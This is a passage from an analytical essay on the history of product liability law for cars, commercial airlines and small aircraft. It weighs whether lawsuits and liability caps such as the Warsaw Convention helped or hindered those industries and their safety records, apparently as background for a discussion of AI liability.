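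Courts soon stopped framing these cases as breaches of warranty. California's highest court adopted strict liability for defective products in 1963, in a case about a power tool, and applied it to Ford the next year. The American Law Institute wrote the rule into its guide for judges in 1965, and by the mid-1980s nearly every state had accepted it. The reasoning came largely from California judge Roger Traynor's 1944 opinion in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. Traynor argued that consumers could no longer judge how a factory had made something, while the manufacturer could prevent defects and spread the cost of the remaining injuries across all its customers. Legal scholars wrote heavily about product liability in this period. *Strict Products Liability and the Automobile Industry* (1968) counted 59 articles indexed in a single year.

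Dean Ball thinks this revolution failed. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he argues that it made companies afraid of anything new, because a new product has new "design flaws" for lawyers to find. His examples are mostly vaccines, medical malpractice, day care and public swimming pools, and he hardly mentions cars. For carmakers, the change was probably smaller than the word "strict" suggests. The 1967 comment calls the practical difference in design cases "quite nominal". To prove that a design was defective, a plaintiff already had to show that it carried an unreasonable risk, which is very close to proving negligence.

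The two tests then became more similar, as most courts began to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the case for strict liability had always been weaker for design defects than for manufacturing defects.

### Liability for the design of a car

Design liability is the part of the law most likely to threaten a manufacturer, because a jury that condemns a design makes every car of that model still being driven a possible lawsuit, whereas a lawsuit over a cracked wheel concerns one car. It came late. According to the 1967 comment, the first ruling against a carmaker for negligent design without any fault in construction was in 1954. The comment defends the earlier courts on the ground that the first cars broke down so often and in so many ways that nobody could have said what a competent design was.

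Lawsuits against carmakers multiplied in the 1960s. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer Harry Philo, in *Automobile Products Liability Litigation*, General Motors faced more than 150 cases over one part of the 1961 Pontiac Tempest within two years of its launch. Carmakers also found that they could be held liable for designs many years old. In 1963 a plaintiff won in a South Carolina trial court over the design of a 1949 Ford, which engineers had probably settled in 1946. The 1967 comment points out that age protects a maker less in a design case than in a construction case, because wear can hide evidence that a worker fitted a part badly but does not hide a design flaw such as a sharp dashboard.

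*Larsen v. General Motors* extended this liability to crashes that the car had not caused. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when it hit another vehicle head-on, and the impact drove the steering column into his head. Larsen claimed that a better steering column would have hurt him less, not that General Motors had caused the collision. The company replied that its cars were not intended for collisions, an argument that a federal appeals court had accepted in 1966. In 1968 another appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, rejected it. The court reasoned that carmakers know many of their cars will crash, so they must take reasonable care to limit the injuries.

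Lawyers use the term "crashworthiness" for the doctrine that a carmaker can be liable for the harm a car's design adds in a crash. According to the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), since the early 1970s "every automotive collision can be the subject of a product liability lawsuit". Most crashes lead to no such suit. The victim has to separate the harm caused by the design from the harm any car would have caused, and by the time a lawyer considers such a suit, the wreck may be in a scrapyard.

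The dates weaken the common argument from cars. By 1968 carmaking had been a mass industry for more than forty years, and three rich companies dominated it in the United States. Their survival shows that a mature industry can survive broad design liability, but not what the same rules would have done in 1905, when a typical carmaker was a small workshop still trying to make its brakes work. The record does support the more modest claim that registrations grew more than sixfold between 1916 and 1927, while injured motorists in New York and a growing number of other states could sue over careless construction.

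### The Pinto

The most famous design case involved the Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970 with its fuel tank behind the rear axle. In 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car struck it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld that amount in 1981.

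The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in 1991 that it is largely a myth, though a widely repeated one, that Ford had worked out it was cheaper to let people burn than to spend $11 a car. Ford had sent the calculation to federal regulators to oppose a proposed standard on fuel leaks in rollovers, and it covered all cars and light trucks sold in the United States. Ford estimated that meeting the standard would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Using the regulators' own figure of about $200,000 for a life, it valued these benefits at $49.5 million.

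On those numbers, the Hand formula would let a company leave the part out, because the burden of the precaution exceeds the expected loss. The result depends almost entirely on the value assigned to a life. With the other figures unchanged, adding the part becomes worthwhile once a life is valued at more than about $690,000, and American regulators now use figures in the millions. Juries dislike seeing a company do this arithmetic at all, which gives manufacturers a bad incentive to avoid estimating risks, because a lawyer could find the estimates.

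Ford agreed to recall 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats in June 1978, four months after the jury's verdict in Grimshaw. The verdict was one of three pressures on the company. The magazine *Mother Jones* had published an exposé the year before, and federal investigators had just concluded that the fuel tank was defective. Nobody can say which of the three would have been enough by itself.

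### Federal standards alongside lawsuits

Congress gave the federal government power over car design in 1966, two years before *Larsen*. The law authorised safety standards and required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects. The first rules required features such as seat belts, collapsible steering columns and brakes that would not fail on all four wheels at once. The 1967 comment predicted that regulators would add such features one at a time and leave most design decisions to the companies, with courts handling what the standards did not cover.

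Carmakers that met the standards could still be held liable, because Congress had said so in the act. In one case, a Dodge slid sideways into a steel pole, which tore through the body and crushed the driver, named Dawson. Chrysler argued that the car met every federal standard and that a continuous frame would have added $300 to the price, but it lost. *Driven to Safety*, which argues that lawsuits have made cars safer, links the case to the strong one-piece bodies that manufacturers now build. That link is doubtful, since Chrysler had been building most of its cars with one-piece bodies since 1960.

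Federal rules can block a suit. Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and sued because the car had no airbag. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of automatic protection, partly because they feared that drivers would rebel if every car had the same unfamiliar device. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that holding Honda liable for not installing an airbag would undermine that plan. The exception is narrow, and in 2011 the court let a family sue Mazda over a rear seat that had only a lap belt. Federal rules had allowed lap belts there, but preserving that choice had not been an important aim of the regulation.

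Lawsuits can also reveal defects that a regulator has missed. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued General Motors, and their lawyer discovered that the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving and cut off the power steering, brakes and airbags. Some of the company's engineers had known about the switch. The federal safety agency had seen data showing a suspicious pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts and had done little about it. General Motors eventually paid a large fine, dismissed employees and set up a compensation scheme. Engstrom uses the case to argue that lawsuits are useful even in a heavily regulated industry. The case is good evidence for that, but it doesn't show how often lawsuits lead to such discoveries.

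### What made cars safer

It is hard to tell whether liability made cars safer overall. In 1921 about 24 people died per 100 million miles driven, and by 1960 that rate had fallen by almost four-fifths. Nearly all of the fall came before carmakers had much reason to fear being sued over a car's design. *Law, Traffic and Engineering Technology*, a paper by the General Motors safety engineer Stonex, shows that growth in total deaths slowed too. Yearly deaths rose by more than 2,000 a year in the 1920s, but by an average of under 500 a year in peacetime after 1930. Better roads and more experienced drivers probably explain much of this improvement.

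The rate then rose slowly in the early 1960s and fell steeply after 1966. Federal standards, strict liability, crashworthiness suits and a national campaign about dangerous cars all arrived within a few years, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. The campaign by itself hurt sales. Sales of the Corvair, the main target of Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), dropped by more than 50%, and *Barron's* magazine blamed the bad publicity. Ford's popular new Mustang was also taking Corvair buyers, so the campaign may not explain the whole drop.

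The most direct attempt to find out whether liability suits made cars safer is in *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 volume edited by Peter Huber and Robert Litan. John D. Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, looked for a statistical link between product liability suits and the death rate in passenger cars and found no significant effect. He also studied the history of particular safety improvements and found little evidence that they had required wider liability. He thought consumer demand, regulation and engineers' sense of professional duty would have produced them anyway, though lawsuits seemed to have made some of them come sooner.

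Murray Mackay, a British crash researcher who wrote another chapter of the book, was harsher. He argued that fear of lawsuits had made American companies more cautious about new safety designs. One reason is that a lawyer can use an improved part to suggest that the old one was defective. European carmakers faced far fewer suits than American ones and still did much of the pioneering work on crash protection. The 1967 comment had similarly warned that manufacturers might stick to "time-proven ideas" if the law went beyond ordinary strict liability and made them pay even for defects that no expert could have foreseen.

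Polinsky and Shavell cite research of this kind to support their doubts about product liability for widely sold goods. It is the best evidence available for cars, but it is weak. National death rates depend on roads, alcohol, speed and seat-belt use, so a moderate benefit from lawsuits could easily go undetected. Case studies rely on judging what a company would have done without lawsuits. The studies also predate the ignition-switch case, in which the suit plainly came first. Still, they make it hard to argue that lawsuits were the main cause of safer cars. Federal researchers estimate that safety technology saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for over half of those, and their effect depended heavily on state laws that made people wear them.

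There is even less evidence on cost. Carmakers don't usually publish what lawsuits cost them per vehicle, and the figures cited in court are mostly the prices of safety features, such as Ford's $11 and Chrysler's $300. Neither would have made a car unsaleable. The Pinto cost about $2,000, so an $11 part would have raised its price by around half a percent. Cars therefore look like wide-margin products, which liability is unlikely to drive off the market in the economic model.

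### Why carmakers disappeared

Hundreds of American carmakers did disappear, but lawsuits had very little to do with it. The economist Steven Klepper counted more than 270 in 1909 and only nine by 1941. The number peaked seven years before *MacPherson* and decades before design liability, and it kept falling while the industry's sales rose sharply. Ford and a few others had learned to make cars on a scale that small firms could not match. Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 in 1908 to under $300 by the mid-1920s, and a company that assembled a few hundred cars a year from bought parts could not compete at that price. The slump of 1920–21 and the Depression put many of the remaining firms out of business.

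The largest failure since then, General Motors' bankruptcy in 2009, was also mainly commercial. Sales had collapsed, and the company could no longer carry its debts and obligations to retired workers. The bankruptcy in turn weakened some liability claims. The new company that took over the business initially left claims from earlier crashes with the bankrupt one, so some people injured by old GM cars lost much of what they might have recovered.

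Takata, a Japanese airbag supplier, is the clearest case of a defect destroying a large company. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, which can break down after years of heat and humidity. The inflator may then explode when the airbag deploys and spray metal fragments at the driver. The fault has killed more than two dozen people in the United States alone, and regulators there ordered the recall of about 67 million inflators. Takata had also given carmakers false test data. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion, and it filed for bankruptcy that June.

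Injured drivers' lawsuits were only a small part of this. Most of the settlement, $850 million, was for carmakers that had bought the inflators, while $125 million went to a fund for injured people. The largest cost was replacing tens of millions of parts, which safety regulation required. Takata could pay only a fraction of that cost, so the carmakers bore most of the rest. Takata, which had about a fifth of the world's airbag market, was another case of the judgment-proof problem.

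Airbag production continued without Takata. A rival bought most of the company's business for about $1.6 billion, and other suppliers made many of the replacement inflators. New cars still came with airbags, which federal law had required since the late 1990s.

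## Airlines: liability with a ceiling

For most of the twentieth century, governments limited what international airlines might owe injured passengers, largely to help a young industry raise money. No American law gave carmakers a similar limit for injured motorists, so aviation is a closer test than cars of whether a new technology needs protection from lawsuits. The airlines' limit covered only passengers on international flights. People on the ground had stronger rights, at least at first, and buyers of aircraft relied on their contracts and on ordinary injury law.

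### People on the ground and buyers of aircraft

In 1922 the body that drafts model laws for the American states approved a Uniform State Law for Aeronautics, which made an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for harm to people or property below, however careful the owner had been, unless the victim's own negligence had contributed. Delaware still has the rule (Delaware Code, *Damage on land; liability*, 2023). South Carolina had a version, and in *United States v. Praylou* a trial judge applied it to the federal government. A government plane had fallen on Sandy Praylou's land and exploded, destroying the barn and livestock and seriously injuring three of Praylou's children.

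Economic theory supports strict liability for harm to people on the ground, since they gain nothing from the flight and can do little to make it safer. But the aircraft's owner might be unable to pay the damages. Ireland's *Air Navigation and Transport Act, 1936* dealt with this by combining strict liability with a limit on damages and compulsory insurance. The American model law instead gave victims a claim on the aircraft, which was worth little after a crash.

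About two dozen states eventually adopted the model law in whole or in part. Illinois did not, and *Aircraft Law of Illinois*, a legal note from around 1930, already said the aeroplane had gone from being inherently dangerous to being "a common means of transportation". Other states came to agree, and the drafters withdrew their model in 1943. Most state statutes now make an owner liable only for negligence, according to Amundsen Davis' *Liability Falls Out of Favor for Aircraft Owners*. Wisconsin presumes that the owner was negligent but lets the owner prove otherwise. American aviation grew while strict liability was common, but crashes rarely hurt anyone on the ground, so the rule probably cost airlines little.

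The privity rule did not stop an airline from suing a manufacturer it had bought from directly, and the two could divide the risk in their contract. Passengers had no contract with manufacturers and gained rights against them at about the same time as motorists. In 1963, three years after *Henningsen*, New York's highest court let a mother sue Lockheed over her daughter's death in an airliner crash without proving that the company had been careless.

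### The Warsaw bargain

In 1929, delegates from about two dozen nations drafted a treaty in Warsaw to cover international air passengers. The United States joined in 1934 after the Senate approved it by voice vote without hearings or debate, according to *Chan v. Korean Air Lines* (1987), a U.S. Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court.

Under the Warsaw Convention, an airline had to compensate the family of a passenger who died in a crash unless it could prove that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the harm. The family did not have to prove that the airline was at fault. The airline had to pay for the family's losses only up to 125,000 gold francs a passenger, but this limit did not apply if the family proved "wilful misconduct" or if the airline had not issued a ticket.

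The franc here was a fixed weight of gold, and 125,000 francs came to about 237 troy ounces, or $8,292 at the official American price of $35 an ounce. In return for this limit, passengers did not have to prove negligence after a crash that might have killed every witness.

American courts have repeatedly said that the limit was meant to help a new industry. *In Re Korean Air Lines Disaster of September 1, 1983* calls this the more important of the treaty's two goals, the other being to make the rules uniform. A Supreme Court opinion quoted in *The Time Has Come* (2023) says that without the limit, investors might have been "scared away by the fear of a single catastrophic accident".

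The cap probably did little to lower the average cost of a flight. Suppose five passengers died for every 100 million passenger-miles, roughly the American domestic rate in the late 1930s, and the cap saved an airline $20,000 on each death. The airline would have saved a tenth of a cent per passenger-mile, while a ticket cost more than five cents a mile. The saving would have been larger around 1930, when flying was several times as dangerous, but still a small part of the fare. The cap did more to limit the worst case. An airline flying 12 passengers could owe them at most about $100,000. An insurer could plan for that amount even without knowing how often planes would crash, so the cap eased the insurance problem from the economic model.

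But American domestic airlines grew without the treaty. Their passenger numbers rose from under 6,000 in 1926 to about 173,000 in 1929, five years before the United States joined. Domestic and international passengers continued to have different legal rights for decades. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Archaic’ Treaty Will Limit Flight 103 Liability, Lawyers Say* describes two passengers sitting next to each other on a plane that crashes as it leaves Los Angeles. If one had a ticket to New York, that passenger's family could sue for millions. If the other was travelling on to London, the family could normally recover no more than $75,000, the limit by then.

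The domestic record is the best evidence that airlines could have grown without the Warsaw cap, but domestic airlines still had help. Some states limited damages for any wrongful death, and Massachusetts still had a $15,000 limit when an airliner crashed on Nantucket in 1958. The government also paid airlines to carry mail, which earned them more than passengers did in the early 1930s. European governments subsidised or owned their airlines. From 1926, American officials licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated accidents, which must have reassured passengers and insurers. Liability limits were one of several kinds of public support, and probably not the most valuable.

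### Raising the ceiling, then removing it

By the 1950s the limit looked very low to Americans. At a 1955 conference in The Hague, the United States wanted at least $25,000 a passenger and most other countries favoured $13,300, but they settled on double the Warsaw limit (*Reed v. Wiser*, Second Circuit, 1977). The United States signed the new terms but did not ratify them, so the old limit still applied to many American passengers.

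In June 1962 an Air France jet chartered by the Atlanta Art Association crashed at Orly airport in Paris, killing all 122 passengers. In *Block v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1967), the airline argued that it owed no more than $8,291.87 per passenger, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that the Warsaw Convention, the treaty that set this limit, applied. Air France therefore owed at most about $1 million for all the passengers, a fraction of what the jet had cost.

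The American government first tried to pair the Hague terms with a law requiring American airlines to buy $50,000 of insurance for each passenger. Airlines, insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the proposed law. In November 1965 the government gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty. On the last working day before the deadline, the airlines agreed to a limit of $75,000, including legal costs, on journeys to, from or through the United States. They also gave up the defence that they had taken all necessary measures, so they became strictly liable up to that amount.

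The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced the ceiling with two tiers. An airline is strictly liable for a passenger's proven losses up to a threshold, unless the passenger was partly to blame. It must also pay losses above the threshold unless it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was wholly responsible. The threshold began at 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit based on several major currencies. It has been 151,880 SDRs since 28 December 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. ICAO put that at about $202,500 in *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). There are "no financial limits" for death or injury, according to the ticket notice from IATA (2024), the airlines' trade association, although people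 often call the threshold a limit.

The table shows what an airline could owe if 100 passengers died and each family's losses exceeded the limit. The last column adjusts for American consumer prices.

| Rules | Per passenger | For 100 passengers | In 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, when the US joined in 1934 | $8,292 | $829,000 | $19 million |
| Hague, 1955 | $16,600 | $1.66 million | $19 million |
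| US journeys, 1966 | $75,000 | $7.5 million | $73 million |
| Montreal, since December 2024 | $202,500 under strict liability, then no maximum | $20.25 million under strict liability, then no maximum | $20 million under strict liability, then no maximum |

After inflation, the strict tier is worth almost exactly what the Warsaw cap was worth in 1934, so the title of Deneys' *Soaring limits airline liability under Montreal Convention 1999*, a law firm's note on the latest increase, is slightly misleading. Inflation had more than halved the value of the original cap by 1965, and by 1988 it had cut the value of the 1966 cap by nearly three-quarters. The large change at Montreal was the removal of the maximum on airlines' liability.

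Airlines hardly resisted the end of their liability limits. Japanese airlines had waived theirs in 1992, and many others agreed to do the same from 1995. By then they could buy enough insurance to cover full damages. Air travel also continued to grow, from about 200 million passengers worldwide in 1966 to 1.6 billion in 1999 and more than 4.5 billion in 2024.

Flying also became much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 1.3 million in 1988–97 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Liability does not deserve much of the credit, although the risk fell faster after the ceiling was removed. The treaty had never protected aircraft makers, and engines, navigation, warning systems and crew training were all improving. Accident investigators probably did more than courts to spread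 the lessons of each crash. Their job is to prevent the next accident, and American law keeps their conclusions about the cause out of damages suits.

### Ways round the cap

While the ceiling lasted, families looked for ways to avoid it. After a TWA flight from Tel Aviv crashed in 1974, killing 88 people, relatives of the victims sued the airline's president and its head of security instead of the airline, claiming they had failed to keep a bomb off the plane. The trial judge allowed this, partly on the view that air travel was no longer an infant industry that needed protection. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed, reasoning that TWA would have to cover its employees' damages, which would defeat the cap.

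Other families argued that Korean Air Lines should lose its liability cap because it had printed the notice about limited liability in eight-point type, although the 1966 agreement required ten-point. The Justice Department agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled for the airline in 1989. The department had its own interest in the case, because crash victims sometimes sue the government too. The cap protected only airlines, and capping one defendant's liability can move lawsuits to others, such as the government or manufacturers.

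### Pan Am

The most important way around the limit was to prove wilful misconduct. Victims' families did this after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people, 11 of them on the ground. In July 1992 a jury found that the airline had committed wilful misconduct in letting the bomb aboard, which removed the $75,000 limit. Pan Am's insurers would pay the damages, according to the Deseret News' *Jury finds Pan Am guilty of misconduct*. In a later claim against Libya, the insurers put their payments at about $485 million, according to the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission's *Final Decision* in that case.

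Pan Am stopped flying in December 1991, seven months before the verdict, so the damages could not have caused its collapse. The threat of them might have raised its insurance costs or frightened lenders, but there is little sign that this mattered. In December 1989 a Pan Am spokesman put the losses from Lockerbie at $186 million, none of it for damages. Lost passengers and lower fares accounted for $150 million, extra security costs for $30 million and security equipment for $6 million.

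It is less clear whether the bombing itself ruined Pan Am. The airline argued that it did in a 1993 lawsuit against Libya, which the two sides settled in 2005. Former Pan Am pilots later made the same argument to the commission, a US government body that rules on claims against foreign states, and lost. Their witnesses gave widely different estimates of how much cash the bombing had cost Pan Am. One economist estimated $861 million, but she left out the extra costs of carrying more passengers. The commissioners corrected for this using her own figures and got only $47 million, as they explain in a separate *Final Decision*. A former finance chief put the loss at $618 million, but he assumed that Pan Am, which had lost money for most of the previous decade, would otherwise have broken even in 1989 and 1990.

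Pan Am had $34 million left when Delta abandoned a plan to rescue it, and the commissioners thought it might have needed more than $500 million. Its Atlantic business had been recovering from the fear of terrorism by the first half of 1990. But fuel prices jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a recession reduced travel, and Pan Am was in dispute with its unions.

The pilots had the burden of proof, so their defeat does not show that Pan Am would have failed without the bombing. Lost bookings may well have hastened the collapse, but the other causes are enough to explain it. Lockerbie hurt Pan Am much more by scaring passengers away than through liability.

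### September 2001

In September 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people, more than 2,700 of them on the ground. The Montreal and Warsaw rules did not limit claims by people on the ground, so the airlines faced lawsuits over the victims and the destroyed buildings. Insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for harm to people and property on the ground from war or terrorism. They offered to restore only $50 million of this cover, at a higher price. Banks, leasing companies and many governments required airlines to carry more, so much of the world's fleet might have had to stop flying.

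Within eleven days of the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), which gave airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had. FindLaw called it one of the largest tort reforms the federal government had ever imposed on the states. Congress soon gave similar protection to aircraft makers, airports and the owners of the World Trade Center, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Aviation security bill approved*.

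The same law created a public fund to compensate victims and families who gave up their right to sue the airlines. The fund paid about $7 billion, and the families of 97% of the dead chose it. Taxpayers therefore took over most of the airlines' liability to the victims. The government also sold airlines the war-risk insurance that private insurers would not. Congress extended those policies until December 2014 (U.S. Code, *49 USC Chapter 443*).

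Because all this help came together, nobody can say how much the liability limit contributed. Airlines used less than a fifth of the loan guarantees, and US Airways and United still went bankrupt in 2002, mainly because they were losing money on flights. The replacement insurance is the measure most likely to have kept aircraft flying, since the old cover was about to end on a fixed date. Aviation was no longer a young industry, but it still could not buy private insurance against a disaster on a scale its insurers had not priced.

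### The Boeing 737 MAX

No treaty limited Boeing's liability when two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157. In both cases, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Regulators around the world grounded the model, for 20 months in the United States.

Boeing has settled nearly all of the lawsuits confidentially, according to La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026), but three ended in jury awards. One jury awarded $28.45 million to a victim's widower in November 2025, and another awarded $49.5 million to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo in May 2026. In August 2026, a third awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations engineer, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). Finn's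 *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Ryan's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court for the Ethiopian crash.

If all 346 families had received the average of those awards, Boeing would have owed about $12 billion. The real total is almost certainly far lower, since the first Lion Air settlements were reportedly worth a little over $1 million each. In a 2021 agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing promised $500 million for the families and $1.77 billion for airlines that could not use their aircraft, and it paid a $244 million criminal penalty. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, mostly in payments to airlines and extra production costs.

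Boeing survived, though it lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, partly because of the pandemic and later quality problems. Neither the threat of unlimited damages nor the regulator that certified the aircraft had stopped it from fitting software that relied on a single sensor. Boeing's survival is weak evidence that other manufacturers could bear such costs, because it raised $25 billion in one bond sale in 2020, sold military aircraft to the American government, and had only one large rival, Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. The companies that built small private aircraft had far fewer such advantages.

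## Small aircraft before and after Congress limited lawsuits

General aviation is civil flying other than by commercial airlines, mostly in small aircraft with one propeller. Three American companies, Cessna, Beech and Piper, had dominated the business for decades when it collapsed. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. In August 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and by 2000 shipments had tripled to 2,816, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's audit office. If lawsuits caused the collapse, it is probably the closest they have come to ending a whole industry.

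According to GAO, the industry's costs for claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, more than fourfold after inflation. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) gives almost the same amounts, but for 1978 and 1992. GAO's dates look right, because *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports a 775% rise between 1976 and 1986, which matches GAO's figures exactly.

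The table uses the manufacturers' annual counts.

| Year | Aircraft shipped | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | About 18,000 | Sales peaked |
| 1982 | About 4,300 | The economy was in recession after a jump in fuel prices |
| 1986 | About 1,500 | Cessna stopped making piston aircraft |
| 1991 | About 1,000 | Piper filed for bankruptcy |
| 1994 | 928 | Congress limited lawsuits |
| 2000 | 2,816 | Cessna had been back in the piston market for four years |

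Most private pilots fly piston aircraft, which have engines that work like a car's. Cessna kept making jets and turboprops after 1986. GAO mistakenly dates Piper's bankruptcy to before the end of that year. *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a Marginal Revolution blog post by the economist Alexander Tabarrok, lists Beech with Cessna as having ceased production, but GAO is right that Beech closed most of its single-engine piston lines and drastically cut its output. Beech kept building its best-known piston aircraft, the Bonanza, throughout the slump.

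### The liability tail

The average small aircraft in the American fleet was about 27 years old by the late 1990s. Before 1994, federal law set no limit on how old an aircraft could be when a victim sued its manufacturer. One suit against Cessna concerned a 47-year-old aeroplane.

In 1987 Cessna, Beech and Piper said liability was costing them between $70,000 and $100,000 for every aircraft they built. *Rhetoric and Reality* (Tarry and Truitt, 1995) explains how the companies arrived at such numbers. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 aircraft in service and pays $20 million a year for liability insurance. If it builds 200 new aircraft that year, the insurance comes to $100,000 per new aircraft, compared with $4,000 if it builds 5,000.

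Manufacturers shipped about 15,500 aircraft in 1976, when liability costs of $24 million came to roughly $1,500 an aircraft. In 1986 they shipped about 1,500, and liability costs of $210 million, including those of engine and parts makers, came to $140,000 an aircraft. If sales had stayed at the 1976 level, the 1986 figure would have been about $13,500. Falling sales therefore contributed slightly more than rising liability costs to the increase per aircraft, so the $140,000 figure can't by itself explain why sales fell.

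The manufacturers can't have added all of it to their prices either. A new single-engine piston aircraft cost about $112,000 on average in 1990, so spending $100,000 of that on liability would have left only $12,000 to build the aircraft.

A company deciding whether to build one more aircraft should count only the liability that this aircraft will add. It remains liable for the aircraft it has already sold whether or not it builds another, just as the heater firm remains liable for its million old heaters. Cessna, for example, spent almost $25 million a year defending lawsuits in the eight years after it stopped making piston aircraft.

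Dividing the industry's $210 million by the roughly 200,000 aircraft then in service gives a rough estimate of the added liability cost, about $1,000 per aircraft per year. Over a 30-year life that is about $30,000, more than a quarter of the average price in 1990. This is far below $100,000, but enough to put off many buyers.

As insurers withdrew, the companies also had to find their own money for claims on aircraft they had already sold. One underwriter at Lloyd's of London was willing to cover the dangers of flying "but not the risks of the American legal system". By 1987 Cessna was covering the first $50 million of claims a year itself, Beech the first $100 million, and Piper all of its claims. Piper had much less to fall back on than Cessna and Beech, which by then had large parent companies and also sold more expensive aircraft.

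### Did the manufacturers deserve to pay?

In the economic model, a liability bill of this size is a problem only if it exceeds the harm that the products cause and the makers could have prevented. The manufacturers said it did. Beech reviewed 203 crashes over four years, all investigated by federal officials, and reported that the officials had not blamed the aircraft's design or manufacture for any of them. Victims still sued for an average of $10 million. The accidents cost Beech about $530,000 each in payments and legal expenses, or more than $100 million in total.

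GAO found that pilot error played a part in 80% of fatal general aviation accidents between 1994 and 1998, and mechanical failure in only 13%. In one case that manufacturers liked to cite, a pilot illegally overloaded a two-seat Cessna and crashed into a building. A small boy who was riding without a seat or a belt suffered a brain injury. The pilot's insurance didn't pay because he had never reported the accident, and Cessna had to pay $1 million.

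The political scientists Tarry and Truitt accept that many suits were frivolous, but describe others that were not. A federal court found that Piper had concealed and destroyed evidence related to a fatal crash in Ireland, and barred it from contesting liability. The worst example involved an older version of Beech's Bonanza, which had two tail surfaces in a V shape instead of the usual three. About 250 of these aircraft broke up in the air, killing more than 500 people. Investigators found that Bonanzas with ordinary tails broke up less than one-twentieth as often.

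Beech had enlarged the Bonanza's V-tail in the early 1950s without moving the spar that held the front of the tail to the aircraft. Government investigators recommended a redesign in 1956. Two years later, an internal Beech study estimated that an ordinary tail would add $1,047 to the cost of each aircraft. Beech denied any defect and blamed pilots for flying too fast. Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot, died in 1979 when a 1956 Bonanza broke up in flight. Beech had won every earlier case, but Beyer's family produced witnesses who had watched the breakup from the ground. The first jury could not agree, and the second found the tail defective. Beech fixed the tail only after this crash and another.

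Much of this account comes from an article in a trial lawyers' magazine, so Beech might well dispute parts of it. Still, regulators had known about the problem for more than twenty years, and it is hard to believe that Beech would have acted when it did without the lawsuits.

### What started the collapse

The timing suggests that lawsuits did not cause the whole collapse in small-aircraft sales, although Cessna's chief executive, Russell Meyer, called unlimited exposure to litigation the "sole reason" for closing the company's single-engine lines. About four-fifths of the fall between 1978 and 1994 had happened by 1982. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) points out that insurance costs jumped several years after sales began to drop. A Justice Department working group found that product liability insurance was still getting cheaper in the early 1980s. In 1982 insurers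 paid out more than 20 times as much for injuries in aircraft as they collected in premiums, so for a while they were bearing much of the cost that manufacturers later complained about.

Tarry and Truitt think the boom of the late 1970s was the real anomaly. Veterans could get subsidised flying lessons under the GI Bill, and a rumour that the subsidy would end set off a rush to enrol, so flight schools ordered extra aircraft. Inflation was high, and according to interviews with people in the industry, dealers bought aircraft hoping to resell them at a profit. Then fuel prices jumped in 1979, the interest rate that banks charged their best customers averaged about 19% in 1981, and the economy shrank in 1982. Manufacturers had sold tens of thousands of aircraft that would last for 30 years or more, so anyone who still wanted one could buy it second-hand.

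Small-aircraft shipments had collapsed before. They fell from 35,000 in 1946 to fewer than 3,000 in 1952, after an earlier GI Bill boom and well before strict liability, and they halved between 1966 and 1970. Sales of other expensive leisure goods also fell after 1979. According to Works in Progress, spending on private boats fell by 66% in three years and shipments of recreational vehicles by 75% in two.

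In 1988 John Baker, then president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), wrote that liability judgments were "merely a symptom" and blamed bad decisions by the manufacturers. Baker thought that if the companies had sold 20,000 or more good aircraft a year, insurance would have cost little more per aircraft than in the mid-1970s. This was a little optimistic, because the 1986 insurance bill would still have been about $10,000 per aircraft at those sales, but Baker was right that most of the increase per aircraft came from lost sales.

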